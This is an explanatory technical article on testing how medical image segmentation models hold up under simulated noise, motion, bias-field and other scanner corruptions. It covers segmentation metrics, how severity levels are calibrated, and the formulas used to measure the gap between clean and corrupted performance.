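# Worst-case robustness of medical image segmentation under severe image corruption

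## What does a segmentation model do, and what is a severely corrupted image?

A medical image segmentation model assigns each pixel of an image, or each voxel (a pixel's three-dimensional counterpart) of a scan, to a structure such as liver, tumour or background. Neural networks have largely replaced older hand-designed methods. A network is robust if it still produces usable outlines when the image is grainy, blurred by movement or streaked by a metal implant. Developers usually report an average score over good-quality scans, but hospitals also produce bad scans, and on some of these a model with a good average score may outline the wrong tissue or nothing at all.

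### From scan to mask

A segmentation model receives a scan as a grid of numbers. In computed tomography (CT), each number measures how strongly a small block of tissue, called a voxel, absorbs X-rays. For each voxel, the model computes a score for every structure it can label, then turns the scores into labels by applying a threshold or comparing them. The output, called a mask, is a grid of the same size that holds the labels. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) treats segmentation as pixel-by-pixel classification. It also gives an example in which one set of scores produces three entirely different masks at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A mask has no way to mark an image as unreadable, so the model outputs one even for pure noise, though it may be empty.

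Doctors and researchers use masks to measure organ volumes, plan surgery and radiotherapy, and analyse large archives of old scans, according to *Pre-Deployment Robustness Stress Testing for CT Segmentation Systems* (Kang, Chung and colleagues, 2026). They also commonly use masks to track a tumour's growth from one scan to the next. The harm an error can do is clearest in radiotherapy. Before treating a cancer of the head or neck, staff outline the tumour and the healthy "organs at risk" around it, because the dose those organs receive is associated with the patient's side effects. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that an expert can spend four hours or more on one case. Their network outlined 21 organs in under 30 seconds, and they expected a human expert to review and correct the result.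 A study that measures thousands of livers may have no such reviewer, so if a mask covers only half of a liver, the study records that liver as small.

### Scoring a mask

To score a mask, researchers compare it with a reference, normally an outline that experts have drawn. The usual measure is the Dice score, twice the overlap of the two masks divided by the sum of their sizes:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

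Suppose the reference covers 100 pixels, the prediction covers 80, and they share 72. The Dice score is 144/180, or 0.80. If noise then shrinks the prediction to 10 pixels, all inside the organ, the score falls to 20/110, or about 0.18. Some studies instead report intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area the two masks cover. In the first case, IoU is 72/108, or about 0.67, so a drop in IoU can't be compared directly with a drop in Dice.

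An empty mask scores 0 if the patient has the structure. If the patient has no tumour and the model correctly marks none, the formula gives 0/0 and the score is undefined. If the model wrongly marks even one pixel in that patient, the score is 0. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand how to count such cases.

Dice measures area but not shape. Reinke and colleagues draw five predictions with clearly different outlines and identical Dice scores. Studies therefore often add a distance measure, which is calculated from the distance between each point on the predicted outline and the nearest point on the reference outline, and the same in the other direction. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values. The boundary distance (HD95) is their 95th percentile, so a few stray points do not determine the result. For example, if 3 per cent of an outline is off by 40 mm and the rest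 agrees to within 2 mm, the Hausdorff distance is 40 mm and HD95 is at most 2 mm. HD95 has no upper limit, and it is undefined for an empty mask, which has no outline. An average HD95 can therefore leave out the patients in whom the model found nothing, unless the researchers set a penalty value for them. *MeshMetrics* (2025) explains that HD95 is also harder to program correctly than Dice, because adapting a definition meant for smooth outlines to voxels takes several awkward steps.

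The normalised surface distance, or surface Dice, is the fraction of the two outlines, from 0 to 1, that lies within a tolerated distance of each other. Nikolov and colleagues introduced their version to measure how much of an outline a clinician would have to redraw, because a mask that is slightly too large all the way round can have a good ordinary Dice score and still need correcting everywhere. They set the tolerance separately for each organ, at the 95th percentile of the distances between outlines by different experts. A surface Dice of 0.95 then means that about 5 per cent of the surface needs redrawing.

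### nnU-Net and promptable models

Much of the evidence on robustness concerns two families of model. The first is built with nnU-Net, a procedure described in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019). nnU-Net measures properties of a training dataset, such as image size and voxel spacing, and uses them to set the layout and training of a U-Net. A U-Net is a network that condenses an image into coarse features and then expands these into a full-size mask. nnU-Net remains hard to beat. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) compared large pretrained models on 34 segmentation datasets and found that none of the earlier models outperformed nnU-Net, while the paper's own convolutional model did so by an average of 0.019 Dice.

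Models like the Segment Anything Model (SAM) need a prompt as well as an image. The user marks something with a point, a box or a rough sketch, and SAM returns a mask for it. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) presented SAM in *Segment Anything* and trained it on more than a billion masks from 11 million photographs. According to *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), SAM had limited accuracy on many medical images when used unchanged. Researchers therefore built medical versions such as MedSAM, trained on 1.57 million pairs of images and masks, and more recently *Medical SAM3* (2026), which takes text prompts.

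The prompt complicates any robustness test. A hand-drawn box shows the model where the lesion is even when the lesion is barely visible, and someone must have been able to see the lesion to draw the box. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) considers text prompts such as "lesion" alongside points and boxes. With a text prompt, the model has to locate the lesion as well as outline it.

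### How medical images degrade

A corruption is a loss of image quality that leaves the patient's anatomy unchanged. The organ stays in the same place, so an outline drawn on the clean scan is still correct for the corrupted one.

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and computes an image from those that reach the detector. A lower dose means fewer photons and a grainier picture. Where bone or metal absorbs nearly all the photons, noise dominates the signal and the reconstruction turns it into streaks. *In situ phase contrast X-ray brain CT* calls this photon starvation. Metal also absorbs low-energy photons more readily than high-energy ones, so beams that take different paths emerge with different mixes of energies. The measurements from different angles then no longer agree, and dark streaks appear around metal implants. *State-of-the-Art Imaging Techniques in Metastatic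 Spinal Cord Compression* names this effect, called beam hardening, together with photon starvation as the main source of metal artefacts. Patients also move, and the contrast agent that brightens their organs does not always work equally well. Kang and colleagues stress that one scan can be noisy, low in resolution and streaked at the same time.

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner fills a table of spatial frequencies, known as k-space, and a Fourier transform converts the table into an image. If the patient moves during the scan, the entries in the table become inconsistent with one another. According to *Swin Transformer and the Unet Architecture to Correct Motion Artifacts*, a change at even one location in k-space affects the entire image. The scanner records neighbouring points along one axis within microseconds, but waits a full repetition of the pulse sequence between neighbouring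 points along the other, the phase-encoding axis, according to *k-Space tutorial*. Breathing and heartbeat can shift the body during that wait, producing displaced copies of the anatomy, called ghosts, along the phase-encoding axis.

How motion affects an image depends on the order in which the scanner fills the table. *An Exploration of Motion‐Sampling Interactions in 3D MRI for Neuroimaging* examined 20 images with real head movement, and reviewers found blurring in 19 of them. They found ghosts in 9 of the 10 images sampled on a rectangular grid, but in only 3 of the 10 sampled in a star-shaped (radial) pattern. The radial images all had streaks instead. Motion artefacts therefore take different forms, and a test that simulates one form gives little evidence about how a model handles the others.

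The fields inside an MRI scanner are also slightly uneven, in particular the radio-frequency field that excites the tissue. This causes a gradual change in brightness across the image, called the bias field, which makes the same tissue look brighter on one side of the head than on the other. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) note in *ROOD-MRI* that MRI intensities, unlike those of CT, also do not correspond to a standard physical scale and vary widely between scanners.

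Ultrasound builds an image from echoes. Scattered sound waves produce speckle, a grainy texture over the tissue. A rib, prosthesis or implant blocks the sound and leaves a region without signal behind it, called an acoustic shadow. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views* simulates this shadow with a dark cone. Two reflecting surfaces close together bounce sound back and forth, and each round trip adds another false line deeper in the image. *Artifacts in Musculoskeletal Ultrasonography* gives needle shafts and metal implants as typical causes of these lines.

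An endoscope's camera works in a wet, moving cavity under a strong lamp. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) simulates corrupted endoscope images with motion blur, zoom blur and compression artefacts, and *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds bubbles and reflections of the light. In keyhole surgery, smoke from instruments that cut or seal tissue with heat also obscures the view.

These mechanisms differ in how much information they leave for a model to use. Under moderate noise, the edge of an organ is still in the data, and a better network might recover it. Behind a rib in an ultrasound image there is no signal, so any outline there is a guess from general anatomy. Researchers grade each simulated corruption in steps, usually five, and call the upper ones "severe", although no physical threshold marks where severe corruption begins.

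### Corruption, change of site and adversarial perturbation

Discussions of robustness often confuse three problems that need different tests. One is corruption, such as noise added to a good CT scan from the hospital that supplied the model's training data. The patient and the reference outline stay the same, so any fall in the Dice score is due to the noise.

A segmentation model may do badly at a new hospital even if the images there are flawless, or sharper than the old ones. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, describe this site shift as a change of scanners, protocols and patient populations, and consider it the principal obstacle to clinical adoption. The cause can't be identified from a drop in the score alone, because the scanner, the patients and often the people who drew the reference have all changed. Boone and colleagues raise this point about an earlier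 multi-site challenge in cardiac MRI, whose organisers did not investigate which features of the outside data lowered the scores. In practice, site shift and image corruption overlap, since hospitals also differ in noise and artefacts, and Boone and colleagues simulate both with one set of image transformations.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to make the model fail. A doctor may see no difference between the altered image and the original. Critics have questioned the relevance of these perturbations to clinical work because scanners do not produce them by accident. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reviews earlier results indicating that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

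Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) put the difference into formulas in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y, corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions:

E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every perturbation δ smaller than some budget b:

min_{‖δ‖<b} P( f(x + δ) = y )

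Corruption robustness is sometimes called average-case performance, and adversarial robustness is called worst-case performance. These terms can mislead in medicine, where worst-case robustness under corruption also involves a minimum, but over a stated list of things that go wrong in scanners rather than everything an attacker could compute.

### From ImageNet-C to medical scans

Current methods of corruption testing began with photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied each type at five severity levels and called the resulting 75 test conditions ImageNet-C. They discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to measure how networks perform on unfamiliar ones. Their results showed that accuracy on clean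 images was no substitute for such a test. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two landmark image classifiers, the error on clean photographs fell from 43.5 to 23.9 per cent, but robustness relative to clean performance barely changed.

Fog and snow do not affect CT scans, so medical researchers kept the grid of corruption types and severity levels but chose different corruptions. According to *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), early efforts each covered a single field, such as dermatology, digital pathology or blood microscopy, and used their own scoring methods. Before *MedMNIST-C*, Boone and colleagues had applied the approach to MRI segmentation, testing 11 transformations at five levels on the hippocampus, the brain's ventricles and white-matter lesions. Some of these transformations rotate or deform both the anatomy and the reference mask, so they are not strictly corruptions.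 *MedMNIST-C* spans 12 datasets and 9 kinds of imaging, but it tests classification, where the model names a condition without drawing an outline.

Benchmarks from 2026 address segmentation more directly. Cui and colleagues define 40 types of image damage across eight kinds of imaging and test two SAM-type medical models. Of the 15 types that hurt segmentation most, 9 were specific to medical imaging, so a set borrowed from photography would have missed them. This count does not prove that medical types are more harmful, since they make up 28 of the 40. Kang and colleagues apply the method to CT, with nnU-Net as the baseline. Besides the usual average score on clean images, they report the worst score on corrupted images and the gap between clean and corrupted scores.

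## How are corrupted test images made, and how is their severity set?

Researchers make corrupted test images by using a program to degrade clean scans that already have reference masks, so they need no new patients or expert outlines. They then run the trained model on the degraded scans. The formulas are short, but deciding how strongly to apply them is harder, and a model can look robust simply because its developers chose mild settings.

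### From a clean scan to a corrupted copy

The starting scans have to be clean, because hidden artefacts would already lower the score on uncorrupted images. Boone and colleagues therefore removed or corrected scans with artefacts first. Researchers then put all the scans on a common intensity scale. Kang and colleagues, for example, clipped CT values to a chosen range and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The researchers next apply an operator, a function that takes an image and a strength setting and returns a degraded image. The model segments the degraded image with its weights unchanged, and the researchers compute the Dice score against the original reference mask. Kang and colleagues did this for 185 scans, 13 corruption types and five severity levels, so each model segmented 12,025 corrupted scans.

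Some operators move the anatomy, so the mask must move with it. If a kidney shifts by 10 mm and its mask does not, even a perfect outline scores badly. Boone and colleagues shift heads by up to 40 mm along each axis and rotate them by up to 30 degrees. Because interpolation leaves fractional values along the edge of a rotated mask, they turn these values back into whole labels.

Studies can differ in how they treat the reference mask when they lower an image's resolution. Boone and colleagues process the mask as well, so they score the segmentation against a coarsened outline. Kang and colleagues keep the original mask, which may include detail that the image no longer contains. Scores for "low resolution" in the two studies therefore measure different things.

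### Five operators and their formulas

In the formulas below, I(x) is the clean value of voxel x and S(x) is its corrupted value. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every voxel:

S(x) = I(x) + n(x), with n(x) ~ N(0, σ²)

The standard deviation σ sets the strength. Kang and colleagues clip resulting values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

Rician noise imitates MRI. An MRI scanner records a signal with a real and an imaginary part, each with its own Gaussian noise, and the image shows only the signal's magnitude:

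S(x) = √( (I(x) + n₁(x))² + n₂(x)² )

Pixel values with Rician noise can't be negative. In empty air, where I(x) is 0, the average value becomes about 1.25σ, so the black background turns grey. In bright tissue, the effect is close to that of Gaussian noise. *RobustMedSAM* applies Rician noise only to MRI. For CT, it uses Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons. Kang and colleagues include a "Rician-like" noise in their CT test, although CT values are not magnitudes of a complex signal.

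Salt-and-pepper noise replaces a random share p of the voxels with pure black or pure white:

S(x) = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and I(x) otherwise

At p = 0.2, one voxel in five loses its value completely and the other four are untouched.

A bias field multiplies the image by a factor that changes slowly from place to place:

S(x) = e^{B(x)} · I(x)

Boone and colleagues make B a third-order polynomial of the voxel's position, with random coefficients between −b and b. A larger b makes the brightness more uneven. Where B is 0.6, the image becomes 1.82 times as bright, and where B is −0.6, it keeps 55 per cent of its brightness. If the program stores the exact values, dividing by the same field restores the image. If it clips values above 1 to 1, tissues with values of 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1 when multiplied by 1.82, and division can't restore the border between them.

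Downsampling shrinks the image by a factor F and then enlarges it to its old size:

S = U_F( D_F( I ) )

D_F computes the smaller image, and U_F fills in the missing voxels by interpolation. With F = 3 along all three axes, one stored value replaces 27. A liver is still easy to make out after this, but a lesion two voxels wide may blend into its surroundings. Boone and colleagues also have a version that shrinks only one axis, because many scans are coarser in one direction than in the other two.

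A test image can also undergo several corruptions in sequence. Kang and colleagues' compound corruption applies Gaussian noise, then a blur with a width of 5 times the severity level, and then a bias field with a strength of 3 times the severity level.

### Adding the damage before the image exists

All five operators work on a finished image, but in a real scanner the noise enters earlier. In CT, it is already in the projections (the X-ray measurements from different angles) and passes through the reconstruction. Unlike independent Gaussian noise, the resulting noise is partly shared between neighbouring voxels, which gives it a visible texture, and its strength varies across the body.

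For *Deep learning-based segmentation of ultra-low-dose CT images using an optimized nnU-Net model*, a team in Geneva collected 274 raw scans from 212 patients and used the manufacturer's software to add noise, measured for each scanner, to the projections. They then reconstructed images equivalent to between 50 and 1 per cent of the original tube current, which controls the X-ray dose. *Low-Dose CT Image Post-Processing Based on Learn-Type Sparse Transform* describes this kind of simulation as the most realistic, but notes that projection data are very hard to get from CT equipment. Public segmentation datasets generally contain only finished images.

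Researchers who have no raw data can compromise by simulating a lower dose from the finished image. The tool used in *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes* calculates artificial projections from that image, generates noise in them, shapes the noise to match what is already in the image, and transfers it back. The paper used this tool to make copies of 61 scans at 75, 50, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of the original dose. Checking such a tool requires real scans of one body at several doses, which would expose a patient to needless radiation. Muenzel, Koehler and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of a Low Dose Simulation Technique for Computed Tomography Images*, therefore scanned a pig at six settings and compared real and simulated images at the same dose.

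MRI simulations are also approximate, even when they work in k-space, because they start from an ordinary MRI image, which has already lost part of the signal that the scanner recorded. To imitate ghosts, Boone and colleagues compute k-space from the image, set every Nth plane to zero and convert the result back. They leave the centre of k-space unchanged because zeroing it would do particularly severe damage. To imitate random motion, they take several shifted and rotated copies of the head, cut a segment from the k-space of each, and join the segments, as if the patient had moved between them. Kang and colleagues make ghosts more simply, by adding faint shifted copies of the image to the original.

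A major practical advantage of simulating dose is that radiographers can readily interpret "10 per cent of the dose", whereas a σ of 0.2 must first be converted to Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. If the range from 0 to 1 stands for 400 HU, σ = 0.2 is noise of 80 HU, and if it stands for 1,400 HU, it is 280 HU. *The Impact of Radiation Dose on CT‐Based Body Composition Analysis* measured noise in real scans of large animals at 11.3 HU at the control dose, 26.0 HU at 20 per cent of it and 40.8 HU at 5 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because noise also depends on slice thickness and the reconstruction method, but the top of the simulated range is well beyond the noise in a scan at a twentieth of the dose.

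### What does "severity level 3" mean?

Kang and colleagues set severity with the same five numbers, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, for all 13 corruption types, but the numbers can't mean the same thing for every type. A level of 0.25 could be the standard deviation of noise or the share of voxels replaced, whereas a downsampling factor has to be greater than 1, so some types need their own conversion. The same levels also do very different amounts of damage. Across the five levels, the best of the models trained without the paper's own method averaged 0.877 Dice under speckle noise and 0.293 under salt-and-pepper noise. Speckle noise multiplies each value by a random factor near 1, so it hardly affects dark tissue, while salt-and-pepper noise can turn any voxel white.

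Cui and colleagues instead try to make the images at one level look equally damaged. They measure this with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small matching windows a and b of the clean and corrupted images:

SSIM(a, b) = [ (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) ] / [ (μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂) ]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σ_ab is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Level 1 covers SSIM values from 0.90 to 0.98, level 2 from 0.80 to 0.89, level 3 from 0.70 to 0.79, level 4 from 0.60 to 0.69, and level 5 from 0.50 to 0.59.

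A binary search finds the corruption strength for each severity level. The program tries a strength in the middle of the possible range and computes the SSIM. If the image is still too similar to the original, the program continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half, until the SSIM falls within the target band. Some corruptions never reach level 5 at any strength, so Cui and colleagues limit the number of attempts. An average for level 5 may therefore leave out some corruption types or include images milder than level 5.

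SSIM also weights every part of the image equally. If an acoustic shadow blacks out 5 per cent of an ultrasound image and leaves the rest unchanged, the SSIM is about 0.95, which is severity level 1, even if the shadow covers the whole tumour. Noise over the empty background lowers SSIM a good deal even though it hides no anatomy.

Experiments with photographs confirm that different corruptions set to the same severity level can reduce a model's accuracy by different amounts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) calibrated ten corruption types with SSIM and a second measure based on squared pixel error. At the highest level, one classifier's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on clean photographs to 5 per cent on those with Gaussian noise and 47 per cent on those with masked patches.

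Boone and colleagues chose their severity levels by eye, looking at many transformed scans and picking settings that ranged from mild to extreme in their experience of multi-hospital studies. They would have preferred to match the range that occurs in practice, but few studies had measured it, and such measurements are hard to convert into settings for a transformation. For noise, they used standard deviations of 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.80 times that of the image, which makes the levels less dependent on a scanner's intensity scale. They warn that very different data may need new levels. Di Salvo and colleagues likewise set the strengths separately for each dataset. Levels chosen this way have some connection to real scans, but another team might choose different levels from the same images.

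Any of these schemes allows a direct comparison between two models tested on the same corrupted copies. Comparisons between corruption types are much less reliable. If salt-and-pepper noise at level 3 does more harm than blur at level 3, the noise may be more dangerous, or its level 3 may be stronger. A usable report therefore gives the physical setting as well as the level.

### Mild tests in papers about new models

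Benchmark studies deliberately use extreme corruption. Papers that introduce a new model often add a short robustness test, which tends to use much milder corruption.

*HSV-Net* (Cheng and Wan, 2026) presents a network that outlines lung nodules on CT and tests it with noise of 10 and 25 HU, brightness shifts of 50 HU up or down, and slices thickened from 1 to 2.5 mm. The study's intensity range spans 1,400 HU, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the stronger noise is 0.018 and the shift is 0.036. On each study's own scale, both are weaker than Kang and colleagues' mildest training settings, which are 0.02 for noise and 0.05 for shifts. HSV-Net's average Dice score fell from 0.901 to 0.867 at worst, and no model in the comparison averaged below 0.77.

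These settings are reasonably realistic. Adding 25 HU of noise to a scan that already has the 11.3 HU measured in the control animals gives a total of about 27 HU, roughly what the animal study found at a fifth of the dose. The test supports a claim about ordinary low-dose scans, but it can't show where the model starts to fail, and with only 12 tumours from 10 patients it is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. The network also receives an image patch centred on the nodule, which indicates the location much as a prompt does.

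In *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, Chen, Mohd Rahim and colleagues (2026) tested their endoscopy model, LiteMamba-Seg, on five perturbations at one setting each: a blur of radius 2, JPEG compression at quality 50, 20 per cent more brightness, 20 per cent less contrast, and a reduction to 176 × 176 pixels, half the width and height of the model's input. On Kvasir-SEG, a public set of polyp images, the Dice score rose from 0.916 on clean images to 0.924 with blur and 0.922 at low resolution. Retraining the model with five different random seeds gave clean scores between 0.910 and 0.920 on this dataset, so gains this small do not show that either change helps the model find polyps. The training images also included blurred ones. The largest loss was on ETIS-LaribPolypDB, a dataset from another source, where low resolution lowered the score from 0.766 to 0.725.

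Testing each corruption at only one severity doesn't show how the score changes as severity increases. The score might stay level far beyond the tested severity or drop sharply just after it.

### When the image no longer contains the answer

More severe corruption does not always make a better test, because at some point it removes the information needed to draw an outline, and the original reference mask stops being a fair standard. If an image is pure noise, a model can only guess from general anatomy, as it does behind a rib in ultrasound. This guess may overlap the reference quite well for a liver but will nearly always miss a small tumour. Neither score measures how well the model interprets images. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of image classifiers, leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often obscures the object.

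This limit depends on both the structure and the corruption. The lymph node study shows a CT scan of a 61-year-old man at 10 per cent of the dose. Two enlarged nodes, 2.3 and 1.7 cm across, are marked, but two smaller ones are no longer clearly visible. The same scan may therefore be a fair test for large nodes but not for small ones.

A low Dice score does not prove that corruption has destroyed the information needed for segmentation. Salt-and-pepper noise severely reduced performance in Kang and colleagues' test, yet at p = 0.2 four voxels in five keep their exact values, and replacing each voxel with the median of its neighbours would repair much of the image. A scan that looks unreadable may also still contain usable information. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference* (2026) simulates "catastrophic" damage to brain MRI, including a bias field that leaves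 the scan too dark to see, but rescaling the brightness for the printed figure made the brain visible again.

Human performance is the most natural limit for severity. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposed this for photographs. It measured how far an image could be changed before people became worse at classifying it, and required the network to cope with everything up to that point. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) extended the comparison to the whole continuous range of severity. It found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur, and warned that testing only part of the range can bias the result.

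Medical imaging has only parts of such a standard. Obuchowicz, Oszust and Piorkowski (2020), in *Interobserver variability in quality assessment of magnetic resonance images*, had 31 radiologists assess the quality of distorted MRI scans. In *Standardized quality metric system for structural brain magnetic resonance images*, the correlation between observers' quality scores fell from 0.85 on undistorted images to 0.65 at the strongest blur. Both studies measured perceived quality, but an observer who rates a scan as poor may still be able to outline a tumour on it.

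Two other studies come closer to segmentation. In *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model*, two observers graded a model's outlines of head and neck cancer. They rated 73.4 per cent of the lymph node outlines usable on normal scans and 27.9 per cent on scans with spike noise, a bias field or motion. For the primary tumour, the share fell only from 79.7 to 77.8 per cent. The observers did not draw their own outlines on the damaged scans. *Towards ultrasound‐guided adaptive radiotherapy for cervical cancer* compared outlines drawn by different people on ultrasound images of naturally varying quality. Agreement was lowest for images with the middle of three quality ratings, so it did not fall steadily with quality. The researchers had excluded the 9 worst of their 44 images, which might have shown where human readers fail.

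The field lacks an experiment in which several experts outline the same structure on a clean scan and on artificially corrupted copies, without seeing the clean scan when they outline the copies. Their agreement on the clean scan would be the baseline, since experts differ even there. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) notes that they disagree substantially about the outlines of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and treats reference masks as approximations. A low score could be clearly attributed to the model only up to the corruption severity at which the experts' outlines drift away from the clean reference.

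## How is the gap between clean and corrupted performance calculated?

A corruption test produces a Dice score for every combination of patient, corruption type and severity level, which can mean thousands of scores for each model. To compare models, researchers reduce these scores to one or two numbers. They use several formulas, and the choice of formula can change which model ranks higher.

In an invented example, models A and B segment the same scans at five severity levels of one corruption type, and an older model serves as the reference. Each score is an average over all patients.

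| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Model A is very good up to level 3 and then breaks down. Model B starts lower and loses a little at every level.

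### Absolute and relative drops

The simplest measure is the robustness gap, the clean score minus the mean corrupted score:

Gap = Dice_clean − Dice_corrupted

The gap is 0.23 for A and 0.16 for B, so B looks more robust even though A has the higher average on corrupted scans. A small gap means only that a model stays close to its own clean score, whether that score is good or bad. The gap is negative for *RobustMedSAM*, which scores higher on degraded images than on clean ones.

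A gap can shrink because the corrupted score rises or because the clean score falls. In Kang and colleagues' five-organ test, nnU-Net scored 0.874 on clean scans and 0.610 on corrupted ones, a gap of 0.264. A network trained with their own method, which adds simulated corruptions to the training images, scored 0.816 and 0.753, a gap of 0.064. They report that the gap shrank by about 76 per cent. Of that 0.200 reduction, 0.143 came from better results on corrupted scans, and the rest, more than a quarter, came from worse results on clean ones.

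Cui and colleagues calculate a separate mean drop for each severity level s and each group τ of corruption types:

Δ_τ(s) = (1/|P_τ|) · Σ_{p∈P_τ} ( M_clean − M_{p,s} )

Here M is the score and P_τ is the set of corruption types in the group. One group contains general types such as noise and blur, and the other contains medical types such as MRI ghosts. Within a group, every corruption type counts equally, however rare it is in hospitals. In the example, separating the levels shows that A loses less than B at level 3 (0.06 versus 0.16) but more at level 5 (0.66 versus 0.24), which the overall gap hides.

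Cui and colleagues use IoU for M, so their drops differ in size from drops in Dice. If the Dice score for one image falls from 0.90 to 0.80, its IoU falls by 0.15. If Dice falls from 0.30 to 0.20, IoU falls by only 0.07. The same loss of Dice therefore produces a larger IoU gap for a good model than for a poor one.

The relative drop divides the gap by the clean score:

Relative drop = (Dice_clean − Dice_corrupted) / Dice_clean

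This gives 25.6 per cent for A and 20.0 per cent for B. Dividing by the clean score corrects for the fact that a model's score can't fall by more than its clean value. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested networks that segment street scenes. Under Gaussian noise, a network built on MobileNet-V2 fell from a mean IoU of 72.0 per cent to 6.4, and one built on ResNet-50 fell from 76.6 to 6.5. Both failed equally badly, but the absolute gap is 4.5 points larger for ResNet-50 because it started higher. The relative drops are almost identical, at 91.1 and 91.5 per cent. Papers that report a "20 per cent drop" need to specify whether the drop is absolute or relative, since a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a drop of 20 points or of 25 per cent.

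All these formulas subtract one average from another. Researchers can also calculate the change for each image separately, since every corrupted image has a clean version. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) does this for SAM on CT slices of the spleen, using a paired Wilcoxon test to check whether the median change in Dice differs from zero. The median change can stay at zero even when Dice drops sharply on a few slices, so the paper also tests whether the number of slices with Dice below 0.5 changes. Its confidence intervals come from resampling slices rather than patients. Neighbouring slices of one patient look alike, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

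### Dividing by a reference model

Some corruptions are simply harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average mixes easy and hard tests. They therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of the older AlexNet on the same corruption type c:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E^ref_{s,c}

E is the error rate at severity level s, and CE stands for corruption error. A second version first subtracts each network's clean error:

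Relative CE_c = Σ_s ( E_{s,c} − E_clean ) / Σ_s ( E^ref_{s,c} − E^ref_clean )

The mean corruption error (CE) and relative mean CE are averages over all corruption types. For segmentation, Kamann and Rother replace the error rate with 1 minus the mean IoU and call the result corruption degradation.

With 1 minus Dice as the error, the errors in the example add up to 1.65 for A, 1.80 for B and 3.00 for the reference. Dividing by the reference's total gives a corruption error of 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, so A is better. The drops from the clean score add up to 1.15 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.00 for the reference, so the relative corruption error is 1.15 for A and 0.80 for B, and B is better. A is also rated less robust than the reference because its relative value is above 1, even though it has a lower error than the reference at every level.

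On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but its error rate rises further from its clean level. Its mean CE is 76.7 and its relative mean CE is 105.0, while AlexNet scores 100 on both measures by definition. DenseNet-121 is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but does better on both measures, with scores of 73.4 and 92.8.

Kamann and Rother found that segmentation networks with better clean scores were usually also more robust. This may be partly because they relied mainly on the version of the measure that does not subtract the clean error, and a good clean score improves that version by itself. They also left out the two highest severity levels for noise, so their noise results are weak evidence about extreme cases. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) extended this kind of benchmark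 to newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

The choice of reference model can distort the result badly. Suppose the reference is the MobileNet-V2 network from Kamann and Rother's study, which loses 65.6 points to Gaussian noise but only 1.5 to a realistic lens blur. DilatedNet, another network in the study, loses 53.0 points to the noise and 7.5 to the blur. Dividing its losses by the reference model's gives 0.81 for the noise and 5.0 for the blur. An average of the two would depend mostly on the blur, even though the noise destroys most of DilatedNet's output and the blur does modest harm.

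### Weighting the severity levels

Boone and colleagues dropped the reference model so that researchers can test a single network by itself. They also count mild corruption more than severe corruption, because extreme cases are less common in practice. Severity level s receives the weight w_s = α^s, normally with α = 2/3, and level 0 is the clean test set. Their weighted mean Dice for one corruption type is:

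Weighted mean = Σ_{s=0..5} w_s · m_s / Σ_{s=0..5} w_s

Here m_s is the mean Dice at level s. A companion measure, which they call degradation, leaves out level 0 and averages the drops:

Weighted drop = Σ_{s=1..5} w_s · ( m_clean − m_s ) / Σ_{s=1..5} w_s

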